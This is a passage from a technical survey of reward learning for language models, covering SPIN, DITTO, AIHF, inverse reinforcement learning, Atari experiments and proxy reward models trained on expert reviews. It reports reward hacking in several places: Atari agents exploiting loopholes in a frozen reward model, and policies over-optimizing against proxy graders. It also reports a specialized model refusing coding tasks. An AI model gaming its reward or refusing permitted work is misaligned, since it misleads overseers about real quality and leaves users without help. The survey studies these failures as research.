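The idea of ranking dataset answers above the model's own predates DITTO. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced it as SPIN, which they describe as a game between two versions of a model. The older version tries to write answers that pass for those in the dataset, and the newer one learns to tell the two apart. With the logistic loss they used, this amounts to DPO with the previous round's model as the reference. Under ideal conditions, one round changes the policy to

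$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of dataset answers and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. If an answer is four times as common in the dataset as in the model's output and $\lambda = 2$, its probability doubles before rescaling. When the two distributions match, nothing changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on performance.

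SPIN used 50,000 prompts, compared with DITTO's seven, and started from a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the same data. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with each round adding less than the one before. Additional rounds of ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. After one round, SPIN roughly matched the same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. However, the demonstrations in SPIN's dataset came from OpenAI's language models, not people.

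Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that SPIN can also become unstable as the model's answers approach the dataset's. Once the two answers are identical, the loss is the same for every policy and no longer guides training. Their version, T-SPIN, adds pairs in which the current model's answer is preferred to the initial model's, much like DITTO's pairs between checkpoints. It also drops the reference model, because a score based on one measures how much more likely an answer has become rather than how likely it is. Under SPIN, dataset answers had higher scores than the model's own but lower probabilities. T-SPIN matched the performance of supervised fine-tuning while using a quarter as many annotated examples.

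DITTO and T-SPIN both drop SPIN's moving reference, though DITTO keeps a fixed one. The DITTO experiments show only that SPIN's design works badly with seven examples, and SPIN was not intended for so few.

### Forgetting and compute

Specializing a model on one person's emails damages its other abilities. After DITTO training on one student's texts, the share of programming problems the model solved on the first try fell from 31% to 13%. Sometimes it refused, writing "I have no idea how to write code." DITTO stores its changes in a small add-on to the network (a LoRA adapter), so a developer can switch them off. When the original model chose whether to use the adapter for each request, the share returned to 31%.

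Training DITTO on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for SFT, mostly because the policy has to keep generating new responses. That is quick for one person, but repeating this for a million users would take 250,000 hours on a single A100, the GPU the team probably used throughout.

### When the model already writes better

The assumption that the demonstration is always better than the model's output is safest for personal style, where the person's own writing defines the target. It is much riskier when quality is judged by some other standard. In the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, people usually preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references, so always ranking the references first would have gotten most of these pairs wrong.

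Sampling more responses wouldn't help, because the error is the same each time. If the tenant forgets the deadline and the model includes it, all ten pairs for that prompt favor the email without a deadline. Asking the tenant to compare the two emails would reveal the error.

One remedy is to check each response before treating it as worse than the person's text. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this with TICL, a method that adapts DITTO's loop to work without training. The model writes a response, compares it with the person's text and explains how the styles differ. If the model judges the response to be as good as the person's text, it leaves the response out of the prompt. Otherwise, it adds the response and the explanation to the prompt as an example of what to avoid.

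### Later tests with stronger models

Cho and colleagues also tested DITTO against newer models on the same two collections of writing, using the ten authors from each whose style the judge, GPT-4o, could recognize most reliably. DITTO still ran on the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

| Method | Beats DITTO, students | Beats DITTO, journalists | Beats author, students | Beats author, journalists |
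|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples in the prompt | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Putting the examples in a stronger model's prompt beat DITTO in three of four cases. In the last two columns, a score of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell a method's output from the author's own text by style. DITTO scored far below that. The students' texts are the better test because, as the researchers note, Claude may have seen the news articles during its original training.

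These results come from different models as well as different methods, and don't show how DITTO would do on a newer model. TICL worked poorly on small models such as Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the examples they were supposed to avoid. So training may still be worthwhile for someone who needs a small model.

Prompting hasn't solved the problem of personal style either. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested how well language models imitate everyday authors from four datasets, using authorship classifiers, AI-text detectors and measures of style. Examples in the prompt helped, but the models still had trouble, especially with informal writing.

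## Training one reward on demonstrations and comparisons together

DITTO learns from demonstrations without any human comparisons. Many developers have both kinds of data, but the standard sequence uses demonstrations only for fine-tuning and comparisons only to train the reward model.

This wastes information in two ways. If labelers compared only replies that were several paragraphs long, the tenant's own three-sentence email would be unlike anything the reward model had scored, and reinforcement learning could train the policy away from it. And if a developer has thousands of demonstrations but only a few comparisons, the reward model learns only from the comparisons. Several teams have therefore trained one reward model on both kinds of data.

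### Expert play in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons on nine video games. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game. The agent first imitated this play, then learned to maximize a reward trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program with access to the true game score made the comparisons.

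The team tried two versions, one in which the demonstrations trained only the policy and one in which they also trained the reward model. In the second version, the program paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random clip of the expert's play and labeled the expert's clip as better. This produced 1,000 extra pairs, called autolabels, without further work by a labeler.

Autolabels made the clearest difference in Private Eye, a game where points are rare. Without them, training on comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone. Autolabels prevented this and also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where random exploration seldom earns points. They made no significant difference in most of the other games.

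In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on comparisons alone made no progress in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons plus demonstrations worked better than 6,800 comparisons without them. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

That estimate includes the time spent on both tasks, which few of the language-model studies do. At the team's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, labeling 6,800 would take about nine hours, while the expert's recorded play lasted between 12 and 84 minutes per game. But a program made most of the comparisons, so most of the labeling hours are hypothetical. Human labelers did about as well as the program in most games and clearly worse in three.

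### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behavior and looks for a reward under which that behavior would be nearly optimal. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behavior that earns a given reward.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe writing text as a decision problem in which only the reward is unknown. Each action adds a token to the end of the text, so its effect is known exactly. Developers can therefore generate as many responses as they like and compare them with the demonstrations, which a carmaker learning from human drivers can't do as freely.

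Many rewards fit any given behavior. If every response earned the same reward, for instance, every policy would be optimal. The maximum-entropy approach narrows the choice by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick high-reward responses. It gives each response the probability $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ that it has under the best policy for the reward $r$, as in the derivation of DPO. Training looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under this policy. The gradient of their average log-probability is

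$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

Each step raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's own responses. Suppose the policy writes the tenant's email with probability 0.2, reply A with probability 0.5 and reply B with probability 0.3. If each email had its own adjustable score and $\beta$ were 1, the gradient would be +0.8 for the tenant's email, −0.5 for A and −0.3 for B. As the policy learns to write more like the tenant, the gradient shrinks, and it reaches zero when the policy's responses match the demonstrations.

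This objective is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning, except that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward model can represent any reward, this constraint has no effect, because any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Any advantage over supervised fine-tuning must therefore come from how the reward model generalizes and from training on the policy's own responses.

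Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that demonstrations and comparisons both help. They cite an older proof that the errors of a model that only imitates can grow with the square of the task's length, because each mistake takes it further from what the demonstrations cover. They also cite a recent result that long tasks pose no special problem if training finds the exact minimum of the fine-tuning loss, but training a neural network can't guarantee that.

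### The joint objective

In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) add comparisons to this objective. Their method, AIHF (alignment with integrated human feedback), looks for the reward model that maximizes

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_{r_\phi}(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

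The first average is over demonstrations and the second is over comparisons. The weight $w$ sets how much the demonstrations count. The problem has two levels because the policy $\pi_{r_\phi}$ in the first term must maximize the reward minus the usual KL penalty. If $w = 0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

Finding the best policy for every candidate reward would take far too long, so AIHF alternates between small steps:

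1. Reinforcement learning improves the policy against the current reward model.
2. The program draws a demonstration, a fresh response from the policy, and a labeled pair.
3. It raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers that of the policy's response, with weight $w$. It also widens the gap between the winner and loser of the labeled pair, as in RLHF.
4. The loop returns to step 1.

For the labeled pair, the loss pushes the two scores apart less strongly as the gap between them grows. For the demonstration and the policy's response, the push doesn't weaken, so the gap can grow without limit. Zeng and colleagues recommend using the logistic loss here too, which makes the demonstration the winner of one more comparison, as in the Atari autolabels and DITTO.

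Other versions of AIHF use less compute by replacing the reward model with DPO's implied score. Direct AIHF adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. Self-Play AIHF adds pairs in which a demonstration is ranked above the model's own response, as in SPIN.

### Adding evidence or multiplying it

Li and colleagues use a small example to argue that training in stages uses data poorly. Suppose an email to the landlord can take only two forms, A and B, which are equally good. There are 100 demonstrations, 50 of each form, and A happens to win six of ten comparisons.

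Fine-tuning gives A a probability of 0.50. The comparisons put the odds of A at 6 to 4. With $\beta = 1$, RLHF multiplies the odds from the two sources, so the final probability of A is 0.60. Ten noisy labels have overruled 100 demonstrations. AIHF with each example weighted equally adds the counts instead:

$$\frac{50 + 6}{100 + 10} \approx 0.51$$

If the demonstrations split 6 to 4 and the comparisons split 50 to 50, the answers are again 0.60 and 0.51. RLHF adds two separately estimated rewards, so the full error in either one carries into the sum. By the usual approximation, the standard error in the first case is 0.05 from the demonstrations alone, 0.048 for AIHF and about 0.17 for RLHF. By this measure, adding the comparisons makes RLHF worse than fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone.

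A second simulation has 50 options, and the demonstrations never include the last few. Fine-tuning gives those options a probability of zero, and RLHF can't raise it because the reward only multiplies the fine-tuned policy's probabilities. AIHF learns from the comparisons that the missing options are worth choosing. A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so low that the model almost never tries the response during training.

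In these examples, any difference between the policy and how often people choose each option counts as a mistake. But a developer usually wants the model to give the better response more often than people write it. Suppose 60 of 100 demonstrations state the deadline, because people sometimes forget it, but 90 of 100 comparisons favor the email that states it, because people notice when it's missing. RLHF multiplies the odds, 1.5 and 9, and includes the deadline 93% of the time. AIHF averages 60% and 90% and includes it 75% of the time. If the email should state the deadline, RLHF does better.

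Giving demonstrations less weight can reduce this problem. If each demonstration counts a tenth as much as a comparison, AIHF includes the deadline 87% of the time. But neither dataset shows which weight is right, so when people write one thing and prefer another, the developer has to decide which to trust.

### Language models and simulated robots

The first language-model experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results.

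| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF with 5,000 comparisons did better than RLHF with 10,000, which suggests that the demonstrations made up for the missing comparisons. However, Li and colleagues took the demonstrations from the winning responses in the same preference dataset, so each one was a model's response that a person had already compared with another. The experiment therefore can't show whether human-written demonstrations are worth their cost.

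The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 208,000 demonstrations from UltraChat and 61,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Models produced both the demonstrations and the labels. The average score on six standard benchmarks was 59.5% before training, 63.2% with DPO, 64.3% with Direct AIHF, 64.5% with Self-Play AIHF and 64.8% with AIHF. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

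This lead may not come from the joint reward. AIHF's policy step used DPO because the team's hardware couldn't run PPO at this size. In each round, it generated new responses and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, while the DPO baseline used a fixed dataset. In the DITTO experiments, generating new responses helped a great deal on its own. Zephyr, the model listed as the RLHF baseline, was also trained with DPO. A fairer baseline would use the same policy step with a reward model trained only on comparisons.

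In a separate comparison of the reward models on RewardBench, adding demonstrations raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell slightly in the chat categories.

They also varied $w$, the weight on the demonstration loss, in Direct AIHF. The average score was 63.5% at $w = 0.01$, 63.8% at 0.001 and 64.3% at 0.0001. Such small weights make sense because a 100-token demonstration can have a fine-tuning loss of 100, while a pair starts with a DPO loss of 0.69. At the smallest weight, though, the demonstration adds only about 0.01 to the loss, so the score should be close to DPO's 63.2%. It was 1.1 points higher, which makes differences of about a point hard to attribute to the demonstrations.

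The robot experiments show more clearly what a reward model can miss. They used 10,000 demonstrations from a well-trained agent and 20,000 comparisons of behavior from weaker agents to train three simulated walking and running robots. For the one-legged Hopper, the average true reward was 3,560 for the demonstrations, 3,025 for the preferred behavior in the comparisons and 2,345 for the rejected behavior.

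RLHF started from a policy that had imitated the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning failed to improve it because the reward model had been trained only on mediocre behavior. AIHF started from a random policy and outperformed both RLHF and a DPO-like method on all three robots. The experiment's design favors AIHF, but it is realistic because developers often collect comparisons from early versions of a policy that later improves.

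A test on movie reviews supports the same explanation. Each method had 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons for training, and its reward model then scored reviews written by its final policy. The distribution of AIHF's scores was close to that of the true scores, while RLHF's was far from it.

### A reward from demonstrations alone

Setting the comparisons aside shows how much of a reward a model can learn from demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through fine-tuning on UltraChat. In each round, they trained a reward model to prefer UltraChat's answers to the current policy's, and then trained the policy against it with reinforcement learning. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with answers scored from 1 to 10, gave these results:

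| Model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, round 1 | 6.33 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, round 2 | 6.60 |

The model improved by 1.23 points without any preference labels, even though it had already learned from these demonstrations. The comparison with SPIN is less convincing. The two methods were only 0.17 points apart after one round, and SPIN's score collapsed in the second round, whereas scores in the original SPIN paper rose for four rounds. SPIN may have needed different settings here.

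Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, get a reward from demonstrations without training a separate reward model. They prove that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, so a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for every token. To extract it, they compare the finished model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

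Here $a$ is a token and $s$ is the text before it. A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one example problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. When the researchers changed the 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed.

The subtraction also prevents a bias toward short answers. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy rewarded with them directly would earn the most reward by stopping early. The team fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset with many model-written answers, and then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. The extra training improved on fine-tuning alone across four instruction-following tests and matched or beat SPIN.

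Related methods are designed for reasoning problems whose answers a program can't check. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers the reward from expert solutions. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains the policy together with a critic that learns to distinguish the policy's answers from an expert's.

### When the expert plays badly

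The Atari results show that, as with DITTO, ranking demonstrations first can limit a policy that already performs better than the demonstrations. The table gives average scores after training with all 6,800 comparisons from the program.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | With demonstrations and autolabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
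| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

In Breakout and Enduro, the agent trained on comparisons alone outplayed the expert, and adding the expert's demonstrations lowered its score. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, but the best strategy in that game is to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall of bricks. The expert never did this, so the autolabels plausibly lowered the score by steering the agent away from it.

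Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the policy's imitation loss during training. This helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's example. No single schedule suited every game, so a developer choosing one would have to know in advance where people are better than the policy.

The agent failed differently in Seaquest, where it never learned to bring its submarine up for air even though the expert played far better than it did. Part of the problem was that the comparisons didn't show how much more bringing rescued divers to the surface was worth than shooting another enemy, and adding demonstrations didn't solve this.

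### Whether alternating updates are stable

AIHF trains the policy on a reward model that is itself updated in response to the policy. This loop might never converge, or it might end with the reward model giving good responses lower scores merely because the policy wrote them. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared gradient of the objective that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds makes the bound ten times smaller. The method therefore approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best solution. The proof also assumes exact calculations in the policy step that are impossible for a language model.

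The Atari experiments suggest that updating the reward model during training can be safer than keeping it fixed. When the team froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent never did significantly better than one trained while the reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it found loopholes that raised the learned reward while its true score fell. During ordinary training, new comparisons closed such loopholes as they appeared.

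AIHF uses a fixed dataset of comparisons, so nobody labels the loopholes that the policy finds in the reward model during training. The demonstration term partly makes up for this, because it lowers the reward of whatever the policy currently writes. For example, if the reward model overrated apologies and the policy began every email to the landlord with five of them, the term would lower the reward for that habit until the emails looked more like the tenant's. It would also lower the reward for a useful habit that the tenant lacks.

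### When comparisons are plentiful

Demonstrations should matter less as comparisons accumulate. In the 1-billion-parameter experiment, AIHF's lead over RLHF fell from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of comparisons doubled, because RLHF gained 0.19 and AIHF gained 0.02. This is weak evidence of a trend, since each setting had only three runs and the results varied a good deal between them. The team also didn't test more comparisons at that model size. If the trend continued, a developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons might gain little from a joint reward.

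In the hardest Atari games, demonstrations helped more when there were more comparisons. Extra comparisons alone did not improve performance on Hero, because the agent rarely reached a part of the game where one clip was meaningfully better than another. Demonstrations got it further, so its clips differed enough for comparisons to be informative. A pretrained language model can usually write a reasonable email without demonstrations. Demonstrations are more likely to help in this way on tasks where the model almost never succeeds by itself, since labelers would otherwise be choosing between two failures.

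## Written expert feedback used to train a reward model

When two attempts both fail, a comparison shows only which one failed less badly. An expert can explain in a written review what went wrong with each. But a careful review takes time, and on some tasks few people are qualified to write one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) asked how few reviews a developer needs if a second model learns to imitate the expert and scores the outputs the expert doesn't read.

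### Two tasks with models as experts

In both settings, a stronger language model served as the expert. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a critique of each story, reasoned about the score, and then scored it from 0 to 100. When it graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the plans on a scale where 50 represents the work of a median alignment researcher. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programs for alignment researchers.

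The *proxy reward model* scores outputs during training. In each setting, it started as the same model as the policy, with instructions to grade instead of write.

### The training loop

One version of the method changes only the proxy's instructions:

1. The policy writes outputs, and the expert reviews a sample of them.
2. The program uses these reviews to improve the proxy's grading instructions.
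3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert reviews about 100 new outputs. If the expert's average score has not fallen significantly, training continues from step 3. Otherwise the loop returns to step 1.

Step 4 detects over-optimization, which begins within a few hundred training steps when the proxy has only the expert's original grading prompt. Ye and Benton check often because they found the damage hard to reverse.

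They also estimate how useful a proxy will be before training on it. An output's *advantage* $A$ is its score minus the average score of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. If a training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, the expert's average score changes by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

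where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose the policy writes three emails to the landlord equally often. The expert scores them 80, 50 and 20, so their advantages are +30, 0 and −30. The proxy scores them 70, 80 and 30, which gives +10, +20 and −30. The average product is $(300 + 0 + 900)/3 = 400$. Because this is positive, training on the proxy should improve the emails at first, even though the proxy prefers the wrong one.

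In practice, the estimate usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because problems such as incoherent or overlong text can appear suddenly. Proxies that agreed more closely with the expert tended to train better policies, but that agreement shrank as training went on. Developers therefore still need regular checks by the expert.

### How much of the gap each method recovers

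The researchers measured success as the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{direct}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

$S_{\text{start}}$ is the expert's average score for the untrained policy, and $S_{\text{direct}}$ is the average score after direct training, in which the expert grades every output. The gap was 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. If the stories started at 30, direct training would bring them to 69, and a method that reached 44 would recover $14/39 \approx 36\%$ of the gap. The direct-training score is not an upper limit, because the researchers stopped training by hand when the outputs became too uniform.

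| Policy | Proxy | Gap recovered | Reviews, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Expert's grading prompt | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| | Rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuned, smaller datasets | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuned, largest dataset | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Haiku 4.5 | Expert's grading prompt | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
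| | Rubrics | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The expert model reads ten outputs, along with its own reviews and the proxy's, and writes a rubric of grading instructions meant to bring the two sets of reviews closer together. For the stories, the program produced 20 candidate rubrics and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 other reviews. Most of the reviews were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization. Both steps use only the scores, so the written comments in most of the reviews had no effect on the rubrics.

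Rubrics helped Qwen in the first round, but later revisions added little. For Haiku, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original grading prompt, so the 35% is not evidence that the reviews helped. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance, and Haiku was already a much better judge than Qwen.

Putting complete reviews in the proxy's prompt as examples was mostly ineffective. The exception was a version with separate examples for each story topic, which recovered about 35% of Qwen's gap with around 5,000 reviews but did nothing for Haiku. Picking outputs that the proxy graded inconsistently, or differently from the expert, worked no better than picking them at random.

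Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole review, from critique to score, worked much better than rubrics. Training on a few reviews made Qwen's judgment worse, while training on more improved it, so this method needs thousands of reviews at the start. The smallest run began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. It recovered about 31 of the 39 points, compared with about 14 for rubrics. Fine-tuned proxies resisted over-optimization well enough that the researchers updated them at fixed intervals, every 500 steps in this run, instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

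Full recovery required updating the proxy. A fresh policy trained on the first fine-tuned proxy, which was trained only on reviews of the untrained policy's stories, did not recover the whole gap. Fresh policies trained on the second and third proxies did. Those later proxies were trained on reviews of better stories, but also on more reviews, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

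### Comments without scores

Each review includes a score as well as comments, so Ye and Benton also tested whether the comments matter by training one proxy to predict the expert's scores for stories without seeing any comments. The policy over-optimized against this proxy within 200 steps after every update, even though the proxy had as many reviews as the largest fine-tuning run (20,000 at the start and 10,000 per update).

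Another proxy learned from the expert's comments alone. When grading a story, it saw the comments but not the expert's score, and wrote its own assessment and score. The program discarded assessments that mentioned the expert's comments, then fine-tuned the proxy to write the remaining assessments without seeing the comments. For the landlord email, the expert might comment that the tenant never says when the heating must be working. The proxy would then learn to notice a missing deadline without such a comment.

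This proxy recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as a proxy that used both the comments and the scores. It also needed only 15% as many reviews as the score-only proxy. This is useful for work with human experts because they could leave out scores, which may vary widely from person to person.

However, the two proxies differed in more than their data. The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the other reasoned in writing first, which may itself make a proxy harder to exploit. A fairer control would let the score-only proxy reason too and reward it for matching the expert's score.

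### What the savings are compared with

The savings of 3 to 50 times are relative to having the expert grade every output during reinforcement learning. For the stories, that would take about 150,000 reviews, judging by the reported ratios. Nobody trains a model this way with human experts. Ordinary RLHF already avoids it by using a reward model, so part of the saving comes from having a reward model at all.

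Ye and Benton did not test pairwise labels, so we can't tell from their study whether a written review is more useful than a comparison. They could have had Opus compare pairs of stories and trained a proxy on its choices in the same loop.

The model-written reviews may also be easier to learn from than reviews by human experts, because a single model wrote all the reviews for each task from one set of instructions, whereas human experts have different tastes and get tired. The same model, Opus, also judged the final outputs, so a gain means that Opus judged them better, and people might not agree. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. They report that results differed more between methods than between repeated runs, but the repeated runs still varied considerably.

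Scores from 0 to 100 could put stories on different prompts on a common scale, which same-prompt comparisons do not. The training algorithm removes most of this information because it normalizes the scores within each group of eight stories on the same prompt. A group with scores from 45 to 55 can then affect the policy about as much as one with scores from 20 to 80.

### Human comments against pairwise labels

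*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares people's written comments with pairwise labels for training a reward model. Its dataset has about 41,000 prompts with two responses each. More than 7,000 people contributed, with up to three writing 50 to 250 words about each response.

A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no judgments on named qualities, such as "accuracy of information: no". The program kept a quality only if every annotator of that response had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million judgments to about 33,000 after merging duplicates. The reward model reads a prompt, a response and the name of a quality, and its score is

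$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

The team compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model picks the better response.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on comments, quality chosen for each type of question | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Trained on comments, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
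| Trained only on whether a response is helpful | 79.9 | 71.4 |

In the second row, the researchers specified which quality the model should judge for each type of question. A Bradley-Terry model can't use this information, which is an advantage for developers who know what to ask for, but it also accounts for much of the lead. When the model instead judged every response by the same question about accuracy, its lead fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, a yes-or-no label for helpfulness did just as well.

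The team also trained Qwen3-32B with each kind of reward. Its score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model and to 55.6 with a reward model trained on comments. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, that reward model reasoned before it answered, so this comparison has the same weakness as Ye and Benton's comparison of comments and scores.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

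Two studies avoid that weakness by letting every reward model explain its choice first. With only two responses to choose from, a model can easily pick the right one for a bad reason, and training on preference labels rewards it anyway. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with people's. When the models picked the right response, their main reasons failed to match the human critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the unmatched reasons may have been valid points that the person left out.

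The team then gave a reward model extra credit when it picked the right response and its main points matched the human critique. For pairs without a critique, another model estimated the match. Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% with this extra credit and 61.6% without it. The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists.

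Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, got more out of the critiques. They had 60,000 labeled pairs, of which 12,000 came with a human critique. A language model broke each critique into its key points, and a smaller model learned to predict the key points for pairs that had no critique. During training, the reward model's explanation earns extra credit of

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of key points it gets right, $u$ the number it misses and $e$ the number it gets wrong. An explanation with three points right, one missing and one wrong gets $6/9 \approx 0.67$. Getting a point wrong costs more than leaving it out. If the reward model picks the wrong response in every attempt, the program shows it which points it missed and lets it try again.

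Compared with training on preference labels alone, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for one base model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for another. In the same tests, the critique-matching method of Wang and colleagues gained 0.3 points on the first model and lost 0.2 on the second. How much comments help evidently depends on how a developer uses them. Some of the larger gains may come from the large model that extracted the key points, since it could draw on its own knowledge as well as the critiques.

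These gains of two or three points are small compared with the contrast in Ye and Benton's experiment, where the score-only proxy broke down within 200 steps. This suggests that reasoning before scoring explains part of that contrast. The evidence isn't conclusive, because benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how well a reward model holds up when a policy trains against it. Li and colleagues did train policies for 100 steps, and the policy trained with their reward model scored 21.4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.2 for the policy whose reward model was trained on labels alone.

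### Revising the output instead

An earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used written feedback without a reward model. A language model revised its own output after reading a person's comment, and the revision became a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. If the comment on reply B is "Tell him when you need it done," the model writes five new versions of the email and picks the one that best follows the advice as the demonstration.

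The team tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The same annotators compared two summaries of each post, commented on a third and wrote an ideal summary. On average, a comparison took 61.5 seconds, a comment 182.5 and an ideal summary 195.5. The table gives these times multiplied by the 5,000 training posts. A method's win rate is how often people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones.

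| Method | Win rate | Hours of labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on revised summaries | 36.0% | 253 |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 35.4% | 272 |
| Best of 64 summaries, chosen by a reward model trained on comparisons | 45.1% | 85 |
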